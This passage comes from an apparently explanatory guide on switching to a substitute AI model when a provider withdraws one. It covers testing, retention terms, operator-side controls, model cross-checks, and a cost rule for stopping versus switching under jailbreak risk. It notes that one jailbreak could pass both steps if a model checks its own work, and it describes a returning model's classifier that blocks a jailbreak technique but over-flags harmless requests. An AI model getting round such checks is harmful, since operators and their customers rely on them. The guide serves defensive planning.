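Splitting traffic evenly all year would give 15%. An operator who mixes models only for continuity should therefore use B only as a backup.

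The calculation assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate, but attackers may try harder in the weeks after a withdrawal. Withdrawals make the news, so attackers can guess that many services have just moved to a less familiar model. As with other kinds of fallback, refusals should not trigger the switch.

### Preparing a substitute

A substitute model needs the same tests as the main one. Sending it a few low-risk requests every week will show whether the API keys still work and the tool formats still match. The operator also needs to know how much traffic the second supplier will accept at short notice, because many other customers may be switching at the same time.

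Data retention terms can also delay a switch. GitHub told Copilot customers that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for up to 30 days, but none from its other Claude models in Copilot. Administrators had to accept this before anyone in their organisation could use Fable 5. A hospital that had approved only models with no retention might have needed weeks of legal review to move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but could have moved back easily.

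Based on the earlier guesses about testing, a standby model costs $16,000 a year to test if there are four updates a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an 18-day withdrawal, and that the standby would prevent the whole loss. It would then save an expected 1.8 days of service a year, so the testing pays for itself if stopping the service would cost more than about $8,900 a day. A smaller operator could test once a year, which would lower the threshold to about $2,200 a day, or it could use an older model that it has already tested.

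### Safeguards that outlast the model

When a developer withdraws a model, the operator also loses the filters built for that model. The operator can keep its own controls, such as a cap on refunds, a list of addresses an agent may contact, staff approval for large payments, and a log of every request. These work the same way with any model. The operator can also keep its own guard model, but needs to test it with the substitute model, which may fail on different attacks.

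Cross-checks need a separate plan. Suppose model A drafts refunds and model B approves them. If A is withdrawn and B takes over the drafting, B would be checking its own work, and a single jailbreak could get through both steps. It may be better to have an older model from A's developer write the drafts and keep B as the checker, which would have been possible in June. If B is withdrawn, staff should approve the refunds until a tested checker replaces it.

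### When stopping is better than switching

The operator should decide this separately for each task. Switching is worthwhile if

daily value of keeping the task running > attacks per day × substitute's success rate × loss per successful attack

Here, as in the rest of the calculations, the success rate is the attackers'. The operator has to count all the attacks that succeed against the substitute, not just the extra ones, because the alternative is to stop, and then none would succeed.

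Take the travel company from earlier, with ten attacks a day on each task. Its usual model fails on 10% of attacks and its substitute on 20%. The value of each task is what the company saves by not having staff do it:

| Invented figures, per day | Answering questions | Issuing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping the task automated | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Loss per successful attack | $50 | $1,000 |
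| Expected loss with the usual model | $50 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss with the substitute | $100 | $2,000 |
| Best choice | Switch | Give the work to staff |

Automating refunds makes sense with the usual model but not with the substitute. Capping automatic refunds at $200 would reduce the substitute's expected loss to at most $400 a day, so switching to it would pay if refunds of $200 or less account for more than $400 of the daily saving.

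If one successful jailbreak of the substitute model could do severe damage, then before switching, the operator should block the topic or remove the access that would allow the damage. An operator that can do neither should stop the service. Stopping may also be better if the interruption will be short and a day's backlog would do less harm than a hurried change might.

Someone needs the authority to apply the rule at once. Fable 5 went offline late on a Friday evening, when the people who normally approve new suppliers were probably at home.

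### When the model comes back

Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned on 1 July because Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The system passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. An operator who had tested Fable 5 in June would therefore have needed to test it again in July.

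Anthropic also restored access to Fable 5 in stages, starting with its own platform and promising to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible. A customer who bought it through one of those clouds might have needed the substitute for longer, so the plan for switching back should depend on the operator's own tests, not the announcement date.
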